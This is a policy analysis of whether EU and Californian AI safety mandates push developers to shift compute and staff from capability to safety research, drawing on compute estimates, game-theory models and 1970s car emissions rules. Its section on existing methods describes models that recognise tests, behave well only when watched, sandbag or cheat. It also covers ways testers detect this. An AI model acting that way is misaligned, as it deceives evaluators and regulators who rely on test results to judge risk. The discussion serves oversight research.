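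This remainder includes safety experiments but also most capability research, so the estimates put no useful limit on the share used for safety. They do suggest that a developer could give safety researchers much more computing power by running fewer capability experiments, without shrinking its final training runs.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the organisation estimates the computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use. The estimates divide the total between research and running models for users, but don't separate out safety. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its computing power to safety was a promise about future use, so it doesn't show how much the company actually uses for safety.

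The remaining figure is Anthropic's 6%, which, as Gan noted, the company arrived at by labelling a single week's work as best it could. A week may be unrepresentative because of what else the company is running. If safety teams use 6 of 100 units of computing power in an ordinary week, and the company then starts a training run that adds 50 units, the safety share falls to 4% even though the safety teams' work hasn't changed.

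The label "safety work" may also cover more than research. If a quarter of it were routine testing before a release, the share for safety research would be 4.5%. But if projects labeled as capability work included safety research worth 1% of the total, the figure would be one percentage point too low. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large either error is, and the errors could easily obscure a half-point effect from a mandate.

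The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research computing only. According to Epoch's figures for 2025, research accounted for about 60% of the company's combined spending on research computing and serving customers. If that ratio still held in July 2026, safety work used about 3.6% of the combined total.

Anthropic took its measurement after the EU's duties had begun to apply but a few weeks before enforcement started, so the figure does not show what a developer does without a mandate. It is more useful as a baseline for measuring the effect of enforcement.

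Sacra's numbers imply that Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If safety work used 3.6% of that throughout the period, it cost roughly $320 million. Even if all the computing had been for research, a 6% share would have cost only about $540 million. These figures exclude salaries.

#### Checking the figure

Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements such as this one. That should make the numbers more trustworthy, but it won't necessarily let the public check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on an early example of such access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was able to publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted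 most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A breakdown of research computing by project might well reveal similarly sensitive information.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more systematic method. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, user, model and data, and auditors would check how the company classified the jobs. Dean and Larsen think their basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. They designed the system to verify a slowdown, and in their example capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%. An error of 6% hardly matters for a change that large, but if it means six percentage points of all computing power, it is larger than Anthropic's entire safety share.

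### Staff

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries around 300 passengers, so this suggests a few hundred people at most. Using what she called a rough estimate of the companies' staffing, Olson concluded that investment in safety roles looked negligible compared with the money going into more powerful systems.

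A count of safety-oriented roles can be too high or too low. It may include people who enforce usage rules or run standard tests, and it may miss researchers on capability teams who spend part of their time on safety. Companies also define safety jobs differently. The estimate is good enough to show that safety staff are a small minority, but not to detect a change of 10% or 20% after a new law.

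The companies could supply better numbers, and the Future of Life Institute asked for them. In a survey, it invited developers to describe each team focused primarily on technical safety research, distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person only once. Full answers would have let outsiders compare companies and repeat the count every year.

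Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a headcount. It reported at least ten technical staff in its Safety Center, whose work it described as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers. Much of that work is probably safety engineering, so the headcount may include very little safety research.

OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including mechanistic interpretability, dangerous capability evaluations and "Automating Alignment". Anthropic named its alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team and safeguards groups, among others. Meta named one team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment and another for AI security. None of the three gave staff numbers for these groups. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind. Four companies did not return the survey, and the institute found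 no evidence that one of them, xAI, had a meaningful safety team.

Lists of teams help establish what kinds of safety research a company does, but they are almost useless as a baseline for spending, because a company can double or halve a team without changing the team's name.

### How AI researchers distort the headcount

Better headcounts would be less useful for measuring research spending than they would have been a few years ago, because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do a growing part of the research. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated in its September post that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research and development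 took about 12% of research computing in the same July week, twice as much as safety work.

OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on agents. Their spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month as of early October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 220 working days, that would be more than $500,000 per researcher, which headcount figures don't include.

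AI seems to have a large effect on the pace of research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic warned investors in November that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

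Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model that helps to show what this means for measurement:

Research progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or AI, and C is computing power for research. If agents let the same number of staff do four times as much work and computing power stays constant, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1.

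Tadepalli challenged METR's attribution of about 80% of the acceleration to AI. When agents make researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give those researchers more computing power for their experiments. Once he accounted for this extra computing power, AI's own contribution fell below half. The model describes progress in AI software generally, so its exponents may not fit safety research. But the basic point probably carries over, since an interpretability team with many agents but few chips for experiments would soon get stuck.

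AI agents can also change the balance between safety and capability research without any change in staffing. If a developer has 50 safety researchers and 950 capability researchers, safety's share by headcount is 5%. If agents double the output of the safety researchers but quadruple that of the capability researchers, safety's share of total research labour drops to about 2.6%. A regulator that tracked only jobs would see no displacement. Safety's share could also rise without any hiring if a company responded to a mandate by running thousands of additional agents on safety problems.

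Computing records capture work by AI agents better than headcounts do. But the company still has to record what each agent was working on, because the same agent may fix a bug for a capability team and analyse a safety evaluation on the same day. Computing records also leave out human judgment, which remains important for deciding which safety problems to work on and whether an agent's answer is right. Until agents do nearly all the research, it makes sense to track both computing use and headcount.

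### Publications

Publications are the easiest output to count because counting them doesn't require a company's cooperation. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mapped the safety research that leading AI companies had published. Its map shows which safety problems the companies write about, but measuring safety's share of their publications also requires counting everything else they publish.

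*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) tries to estimate the share of three developers' published research that is about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which went back only to 2023. He gave the titles to a Gemini language model, which estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a separate curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

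The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's decline a very robust trend and the biggest surprise in the data. It seems to contradict Anthropic's reputation as the most safety-focused of the three, although the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

This is weak evidence of a fall in Anthropic's safety research. A commenter on Finke's post pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety articles appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. Finke agreed that a second version should include it. He also suggested that the company's capability teams might simply have become more vocal. Sorting publications by title alone adds errors, and the method gives a short blog post as much weight as a paper that took a large team a year.

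The most serious objection to using publications to measure safety's share of research is that frontier developers rarely publish work that would help competitors build better language models, but are more willing to publish safety work. If a company completes 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the others, safety makes up 47% of its publications but only 10% of its research. If it later publishes 32 of the other projects instead of 9, safety's share of publications falls to 20%, although the research has not changed.

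Google DeepMind's safety share is biased for a different reason. The company publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which makes its safety share look small beside that of a company working almost entirely on such models. One commenter concluded that public data cannot answer the question, because the relevant figure is the safety share of research on frontier language models, and companies publish little of that research. Finke replied that he would have expected at least the successful results to come out after about six months. The commenter's view is more plausible for frontier capability research, since a company would want to keep secret any method that still gives it an advantage.

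Publication counts could help measure a mandate's effect on safety research if companies kept the same publishing habits, but a mandate may change those habits. The EU's rules and the state laws require developers to disclose more about their safety practices, so developers may well publish more safety papers without doing more safety research.

### Current estimates and their biases

| Measure | Best current value | Main biases |
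|---|---|---|
| Money | No published safety total in the accounts of Anthropic, MiniMax or Z.ai. Anthropic's safety computing may have cost $320–540 million in the first half of 2026 | Applies one week's share to six months; leaves out salaries; moves with chip prices |
| Computing power | About 6% of Anthropic's research computing, 13–20 July 2026 | Single week; the company's own labels; may include routine testing; EU duties already in force |
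| Staff | At most a few hundred people, going by Olson's rough estimate; at least 10 at Z.ai, according to the Future of Life Institute | Unclear job categories; includes non-research roles; ignores work by AI agents |
| Publications | Safety share rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, according to Finke | Most frontier capability research is secret; missed Anthropic's alignment blog; counts every item equally |

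## The argument that mandates redirect research, premise by premise

If safety work uses only about 6% of a leading developer's research computing, a mandate has plenty of room to raise the share. The argument that it would do so has five premises:

1. The rule requires more than the developer would do anyway.
2. Existing methods cannot meet the requirement.
3. The regulator can tell real compliance from its appearance.
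4. In-house research is the developer's cheapest response.
5. The resources come from capability research and not from other safety work.

The argument needs all five premises, though the last is slightly stronger than necessary because newly raised money would also count as redirection. If the premises were independent and each held for 80% of developers, all five would hold for only about a third of developers. In practice they are linked, mostly because the regulator's strictness affects nearly everything else.

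### Whether the rules go beyond existing practice

CSET thought the EU's Code of Practice went far beyond industry practice in 2025. In support, it cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos in AI Frontiers, compared the Code with the companies' own safety policies. None of the policies comprehensively covered the Code's four compulsory risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies also tended only to compare a model's test scores with a threshold, whereas the Code requires them to work out how harm could happen and how likely it is.

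Anthropic saw more continuity with its existing policy. When it announced that it would sign, it said that the Code's mandatory frameworks "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy introduced nearly two years earlier. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, also thought the frameworks mirrored policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had, although the Code made them more specific. Prović works at the EU's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

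The think tank Brookings concluded that much of California's SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the law requires a company to follow its own safety framework but does not specify the standards or methods the framework must include. A developer that describes its current practice therefore has little new to do. Governor Gavin Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough", as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes.

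Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different companies. The legal affairs publication Lawfare pointed out that SB 53 formalises what a few developers, such as Anthropic, were doing voluntarily, but also binds developers that had not followed best practice. This complicates the argument that mandates redirect research. The companies that must change most are those that are behind, and they can usually catch up by copying the leaders, which is compliance work or safety engineering rather than research. The leaders are more likely to need new methods to go further, but they already do much of what the rules require.

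The best reply is that the leaders might not have kept up their safety work without a mandate. Ticong's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports Anthropic's argument that a legal duty stops rivals from rolling back their safety commitments to gain an edge. A mandate that prevented a decline in safety work would redirect research even if nothing visibly changed.

There are signs of such pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites press reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model. OpenAI also disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. Trout argues for compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a stake in showing that the market falls short. However, the reports come from news organisations such as the *Washington Post*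 and CNBC.

SB 53 would probably not have saved the superalignment team. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a company that changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise to run certain tests does not oblige the company to keep a research group. Anthropic now has a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and other laws, while its voluntary policy covers what it considers best practice, even where that exceeds legal requirements. For such a company, the voluntary policy probably leads to more research than the legal one.

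### Whether existing methods are good enough

A demanding rule leads to research only if the developer cannot satisfy it with existing methods. Regulators sometimes deliberately set performance standards that no method available at the time can meet at acceptable cost. These are called technology-forcing standards, and the American limits on car exhaust in the 1970s are an example.

One of the Code's requirements might be like this, though most of the Code is not. Evaluation results must be valid, and testers must minimise the risk that the model deceives them. Nobody knows how to do this reliably with a model that can recognise a test.

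Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well only when tested, or, as Li and colleagues explain, it might behave badly because it has concluded that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a test of its abilities, it might deliberately underperform, or use the fact that it is being tested to cheat. A developer that suspects one of these distortions often cannot tell which way to correct the score.

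Current tests are also easy for models to recognise. On a subset of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly labelled the transcripts as evaluations more than 83% of the time on average. All three developers have since released newer models, which can probably recognise tests even more reliably, because the newest model in each company's line did best in the study.

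Developers have several ways to tackle the problem, but each has a serious weakness:

- They can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed such signs in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these rates are only a lower bound.
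- They can build tests from real conversations by removing the end and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages in this way. The identity of the model in the original conversation still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the result seemed.
- They can ask the model whether it is looking at a test, which was the main method in the study. This works only if the model answers honestly, an assumption that neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers had tested.
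- They can look inside the model. Researchers have found internal signals of evaluation awareness, and altering such signals changes safety-relevant behaviour. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed commercial model unless the developer gives them access.

An unsolved problem can lower the legal standard instead of forcing developers to research a solution. The Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". If nobody can build a test that models fail to recognise, then the state of the art is a recognisable test, and a developer that uses one has arguably complied.

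The Code's rule on releases partly answers this objection. A developer may release a model only if the risks are acceptable with a safety margin, and a test the model probably recognised is poor evidence that they are. Li and colleagues recommend publishing evaluation-awareness scores next to the test results. If the AI Office required these scores but only filed them, developers would just have one more routine measurement to make. If it refused to accept results with high scores, developers would need a better test or some other evidence. Evaluation awareness is a real gap in the science, but the regulator decides whether companies must address it to comply.

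### Whether the regulator can see the difference

A model that behaves well only during tests can mislead the regulator as easily as the developer, since both see the same result. But the developer also knows which tests it tried and dropped, what was in the training data and what its researchers are worried about.

Prović thought the AI Office would need many technical experts to examine complex systems, and suggested that it follow the UK's AI Safety Institute in hiring them from technology companies. The office would also need the political will to resist pressure from the American government. The workload could also be a problem, because the drafters had 5 to 15 developers in mind, while by Prović's estimate the computing threshold already covered about 33 models in July 2025.

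California gives its officials weaker legal grounds to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, criticises SB 53 for holding companies to their own commitments without verification. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A company that invents a test result would break that rule, but it's much less clear that a company would break it by accurately reporting a result that means very little.

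A regulator doesn't have to know as much as the developer, though. The Commission can demand access to a model and run its own tests, and it receives reports from several competing companies. If one company reports that its model recognises a standard test 85% of the time, the AI Office can ask the others for the same figure. Employees may also report problems. These methods should catch a company that skips a compulsory test or uses one that its competitors have abandoned. They are less likely to catch a company whose tests look competent but whose researchers privately doubt the results.

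### Whether research is the cheapest response

Even a developer that expects the regulator to notice has other options. It can buy a testing service, delay or restrict the release, leave the market, lobby for weaker rules or risk the fine. The last of these is the easiest to price:

Expected fine = chance of a fine × fine as a share of turnover × turnover

A hypothetical developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum EU fine of 3%, or €600 million. If it does nothing and has a 20% chance of receiving the maximum fine, its expected fine is €120 million, or 0.6% of turnover. The table compares doing nothing with three other responses. All the costs and probabilities are invented, and the last column assumes that the company faces the same risk with each of four successive models.

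| Response | Cost | Chance of maximum fine | Expected total, one model | Expected total, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €0 | 20% | €120m | €480m |
| Buy standard tests | €10m per model | 10% | €70m | €280m |
| Restrict the model in the EU | €50m per model | 5% | €80m | €320m |
| Develop a better method in-house | €100m once | 5% | €130m | €220m |

For a single model, research is the most expensive option in the table, even though it halves the risk that remains after standard testing. The company would save €60 million by buying tests instead. Research would have the lower expected cost only if a company that relied on standard tests had more than a 20% chance of the maximum fine. The regulator's ability to recognise weak evidence therefore matters financially, because if good and bad tests lead to the same chance of a fine, the company always saves money by choosing the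 cheaper test.

Over four models, research is the cheapest option because the company pays for the method once and keeps using it. But this assumes the method continues to work. If the next generation of models could recognise the new test, the company would have to pay again. A developer that thinks only about its next release will also undervalue research. Trout argues that AI startups are under pressure to think this way, because falling behind competitors is a more immediate threat to them than a rare disaster.

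AI Frontiers doubts that fines will deter companies whose expenses far exceed their revenues. If a company spends twice its revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue is only 1.5% of its spending. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is smaller still. With the same 20% chance of a fine, the expected cost of one violation is $200,000, which would fund little research.

The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn could matter more than the fine. Suppose the fine came with a withdrawal that cost the hypothetical company another €1 billion. For one model, the expected total cost would rise to €170 million with standard tests and €180 million with research, so research would become only slightly more expensive than standard tests. But restricting the model would now be the cheapest choice, at €130 million. A harsher penalty makes companies more careful, but they may respond by offering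 European customers less.

Leaving the EU would be a drastic way to avoid these costs. If Europe provided a fifth of the company's turnover, the company would give up €4 billion in sales a year. Delay is more credible, since Prović mentions that developers have threatened to postpone European releases, and they could keep earning money elsewhere in the meantime. CSET thinks developers are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions because training is so expensive, but a company can delay or restrict the same model without retraining it.

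A developer can also keep its most capable model for its own use. According to AI Frontiers, the AI Act covers only models placed on the EU market, so it does not cover a model that a company uses exclusively for internal research. SB 53 does cover internal use. This gap in the EU's rules is serious for loss of control, since a model working inside the company could do harm without reaching a customer.

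Lobbying is cheap by comparison. In 2025, 46 chief executives asked the EU for a two-year pause in the obligations for general-purpose models. If spending €5 million on lobbying lowered the hypothetical company's chance of a fine from 20% to 15%, its expected fine would fall by €30 million.

In-house research has the best chance of beating these alternatives where outsiders can't do the work. Evaluation awareness may be such a case. Li and colleagues had to assemble their examples of real use from public sources, which probably don't match any one company's traffic. A developer has its own traffic and can examine its model's internal activity whenever it likes. By contrast, an outside laboratory can run a standard test of biological knowledge about as well as the developer.

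### Where the resources would come from

A company that decides to do the research still needs people and chips for it. Its own safety researchers are often the obvious choice because they already know how to design a test for deception, while a capability researcher would take longer to become useful. The quickest way to staff a new evaluation project may be to take people from interpretability or robustness. Chips are much easier to reassign because the same hardware can run both safety and capability experiments. A mandate may therefore draw computing power from capability research but staff from safety research.

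Hiring more people doesn't fully solve the problem, because the number of trained scientists cannot grow quickly. Most research spending goes on salaries, and in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that increases in US government research spending significantly raised researchers' wages, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that ignored this effect could overstate the effectiveness of research funding by 30% to 50%. Higher wages also made research more expensive for companies that received no government money.

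The same could happen if several developers tried to hire safety researchers at once. Suppose a company raised its safety payroll from $500 million to $600 million while salaries rose by 10%. It would spend 20% more but get only about 9% more work. Some of the new hires would come from universities and nonprofits, so total safety research would grow by less than the company's own. The effect Goolsbee found may be weaker in AI than in aeronautics, because developers spend so much of their research money on chips and can give some of the work to AI agents.

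Economists have studied regulation's effect on research most closely in environmental policy. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer compared American manufacturing industries' pollution-control spending with their later research spending, using data from the 1970s and 1980s. Following the same industries over time let them control for lasting differences between industries such as chemicals and furniture. A 10% increase in compliance costs was associated with about 1.5% more research spending. They found little evidence that higher compliance costs led to more patents.

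This is mildly encouraging, but Jaffe and Palmer measured all of an industry's research, so their result doesn't show whether the additional money went into cleaner production or something else. Patents may not have risen because the research achieved little, or because companies didn't patent what they learned.

Richard Kneller and Edward Manderson separated environmental research from other research in *Environmental Regulations and Innovation Activity in UK Manufacturing Industries* (2012), which covers 2000 to 2006. They found that greater pressure to reduce pollution increased environmental research, but they found no increase in total research. Their results were consistent with environmental research crowding out other research. This is the most favourable of these results for the argument that mandates redirect research, because if safety research rises and total research stays the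 same, safety's share goes up.

In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?* (2012), David Popp and Richard Newell linked companies' patents to their financial data to look for crowding out within individual companies. They found that companies that patented more in alternative energy patented less in other areas. The reason seemed to be that companies were moving research towards more profitable opportunities, not that they were short of money. The patents most likely to disappear were for technologies that made fossil fuels more productive, such as refining and exploration. The parallel in AI would be a developer that moved people from capability research to safety because safety had become more valuable.

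These studies make it plausible that new research demands draw on a company's other research, but they don't settle what would happen at an AI developer. Popp and Newell studied a shift towards a particular technology, not the effect of a legal duty. The British study counts all environmental research as one category, so its data would show no change if a company moved staff from one environmental problem to another. The equivalent move at an AI developer, from interpretability to compulsory biological testing, is the displacement that matters most here. Such moves are probably more common when a deadline is close than when the company has a year or two to hire and train people.

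### Two formal models of a minimum standard

Two groups of researchers have used game theory to work out how companies would respond to a legal minimum for safety. Both analyses assume that a developer sells access to an AI model to companies that adapt it for their own customers. The groups disagree about whether a weak rule can do harm.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a game in which a regulator first announces a minimum safety standard. The developer then invests in the AI model's performance and safety, and a specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals, adds its own investment. The two share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety.

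In the basic example, they split the revenue equally and the cost of an investment is its square. If d is the developer's investment in safety and s is the specialist's, their gains from safety are:

Developer: ½(d + s) − d²

Specialist: ½(d + s) − s²

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each do best by investing 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with a level of at least 0.4, below the 0.5 they already reach. The developer can then invest nothing, because the specialist must supply the whole 0.4. This raises the developer's gain from 0.1875 to 0.2 and lowers the product's safety level to 0.4. The specialist is worse off but still earns enough from the product's performance to stay in business.

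Raising the specialist's minimum to 0.6 makes the product safer than it was without regulation, but the developer still invests nothing. So a rule aimed at the companies that use AI models can improve safety while reducing the frontier developer's effort.

A rule that applies only to the developer does not backfire. If the developer must invest 0.3, the specialist still adds 0.25, and safety rises to 0.55. Suitable rules for both companies can make both better off. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the final product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company gains 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Without the rules, each invests too little because it pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the resulting revenue.

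Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring. In the model, one developer supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The developer decides how much safety training data to collect and then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies decide how much data of their own to add, and then compete for sales. More data means fewer accidents, but each additional unit helps less than the last, so a company stops adding data when another unit would cost more than it saves.

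Call that stopping point K, the legal minimum for the agency's chatbot M, and the developer's contribution D. The agency then adds:

max(0, max(K, M) − D)

If K is 10 and the developer's contribution, D, is 4, the agency adds 6 units to bring the total to 10. A minimum total of 8 changes nothing, because the chatbot already exceeds it. A minimum total of 12 makes the agency add 8 units, while the developer still contributes 4 in this example. If the regulator instead requires the developer to contribute 7, the agency cuts its share to 3 and the total stays at 10. The total rises only if the developer must contribute more than 10. Strict rules also reduce profits, so agencies may stop using the model or the developer may leave the market.

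The models differ mainly in what happens when the developer does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist normally adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, so a developer that cuts its investment has a less safe product and less revenue. The legal minimum reduces that loss by forcing the specialist to fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, the agencies fill the gap up to K even without a law, so a minimum below K gives the developer no new opportunity to do less.

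The models also differ in how the developer is paid. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after investing, and agencies that have to do more safety work themselves will pay less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer receives a share of the revenue and bears none of the specialist's costs. Backfiring persisted when they let the developer and specialist bargain over that share, but the bargaining took place before either had invested.

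Tsoy's result formalises the codification objection that frontier developers already exceeding the minimum have no reason to change. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers lesser errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, which more training data predictably reduces. The EU's systemic-risk duties concern a different kind of harm. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which leaves out the regulator's difficulty in recognising real compliance. "Investment" means safety training data in his model and an abstract quantity in Laufer and colleagues' model, so neither can show how much of the additional effort would be research.

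### The free-rider problem

Both models centre on a single developer, but real developers have competitors who can use their published safety findings without paying for them. Trout expects this to leave exploratory safety research undersupplied, because the company that does it pays a large upfront cost and much of the benefit goes to others. He doesn't think the problem affects all safety work equally. Competition already encourages developers to stop their models from inventing facts, because that improves the product, but work on preventing rare catastrophes gives a company much less to sell.

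A mandate makes a solution more valuable to every developer, but each would still prefer that someone else paid for it. Suppose a better test for deception costs €100 million to develop and would save each of five developers €60 million in expected fines and delays. Together they would gain €200 million after development costs, but a company that funded the test alone would lose €40 million. If stricter enforcement raised the savings to €120 million each, a company would gain by funding the test alone, but it would gain more if a rival funded and published it.

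The Code's state-of-the-art requirement has mixed effects on this problem. A developer that publishes a better test can raise the standard its competitors have to meet, which is attractive if it can run the test more cheaply than they can. But publishing also raises the standard for the developer itself, so one with an expensive new method may prefer not to publish it.

Developers could share the cost. Anthropic credits the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with a critical role in establishing common safety practices and evaluation standards. If all five companies in the example paid €20 million, each would be €40 million better off. A company that refused to join would save another €20 million if the other four went ahead and published the results.

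## Car regulation: a standard that existing engines could not meet

When companies share the cost of safety research, they may also lose their reason to compete at it. The US government accused American carmakers of something similar in 1969. A year later, Congress imposed exhaust limits that no car on the market could meet. Those limits are the strongest historical case of a mandate leading an industry to do new research.

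### The joint research agreement

In 1951, the chemist A. J. Haagen-Smit showed that car exhaust was a key cause of Southern California's smog. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979) describes how General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors formed a joint committee with other firms in 1955 to study the problem. In 1957, the committee's researchers concluded that the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) from exhaust was a catalytic converter, a canister of chemically active material in the exhaust system. They warned readers not to expect one on a car soon.

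The companies also agreed in 1955 to license pollution-control patents to one another. This eased the free-rider problem but gave each company less to gain from developing a technology first. The Justice Department charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution-control research, development and installation, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting liability. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential emission-control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981).

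No court in that case found that the agreement had delayed cleaner cars, but events in California in 1964 suggest that the companies could move faster than they said. The state could require exhaust controls within a year of certifying that practical, affordable devices existed. In March, the carmakers said they could not add controls before the 1967 models. In June, California certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters developed by outside firms. By August, the carmakers had decided they could equip their 1966 models, using their own engine adjustments and air pumps.

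According to Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the Justice Department argued that the carmakers had acted only because outsiders had developed similar devices. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would inhibit joint work on pollution. Both arguments apply to AI developers that cooperate through an industry body. Sharing a test saves money, but a regulator learns less if every developer gives it the same account of what is feasible.

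### The 1970 Clean Air Act and its delays

Carmakers responded to the first federal exhaust limits, for 1968 models, by adjusting carburettors and ignition timing. The Clean Air Act of 1970 was much stricter, requiring a 90% cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

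The Act allowed the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant a one-year extension, but only to companies that had made "all good faith efforts" to comply. William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's head, turned down the first applications in spring 1972. Four companies sued, and a federal court ordered new hearings. In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the extra year for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and the agency extended the nitrogen oxide deadline that July.

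Congress and the EPA postponed the limits several more times. Dexter's figures, in grams per mile, show how far the final schedule departed from the original:

| Limit | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–71 models | 4.1 | 34 | None |
| Original limit for 1975 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Original limit for 1976 models | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Actual limit for 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
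| Limit for 1982 models, set in 1977 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Even the weaker 1975 limits required cuts of roughly 60% in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions, and the EPA had set them to encourage catalytic converters. General Motors put converters on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75%, Ford on 70% and American Motors on a third. A converter added about $110 to the price of a car.

The law pushed carmakers to improve a technology that already existed. Companies sold catalytic converters for other uses, such as mining machinery, and the car industry's own researchers had tested them in the 1950s. Carmakers still needed a converter that they could mass-produce and that would keep working for 50,000 miles, even though the lead in ordinary petrol ruined catalysts. Nobody could be sure of the result or the cost, so much of this work would count as research under the OECD's definition.

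### Why documents could not satisfy the rule

The Act set a numerical emissions limit and let carmakers choose how to meet it. Before selling a model, a company had to run test cars through a set driving cycle, measure the exhaust and obtain a certificate. It could not argue instead that its own analysis showed 0.6 grams of hydrocarbons per mile to be acceptable. Selling uncertified cars could bring a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost at the time.

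Development tests exposed weak designs quickly. According to the National Academies, hydrocarbon emissions in one group of Ford cars averaged 0.46 grams per mile after 4,000 miles and 0.73 after 36,000. In another group, they rose only from 0.34 to 0.40, just inside the original limit. The first group exceeded that limit at both readings, and a longer report on its system would not have made it pass. Ford, or a regulator with the same measurements, could see which system was deteriorating.

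Companies could still dispute test results under the rules. In 1972, Engelhard, a catalyst manufacturer, announced that its converter had met the 1975 limits over 50,000 miles. Ford replied that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that would not be commercially available, and had not followed the official driving cycle. These objections were serious, but an engineer could check them because they concerned specific test conditions. Disputes about whether an AI model has deceived its testers are much harder to settle.

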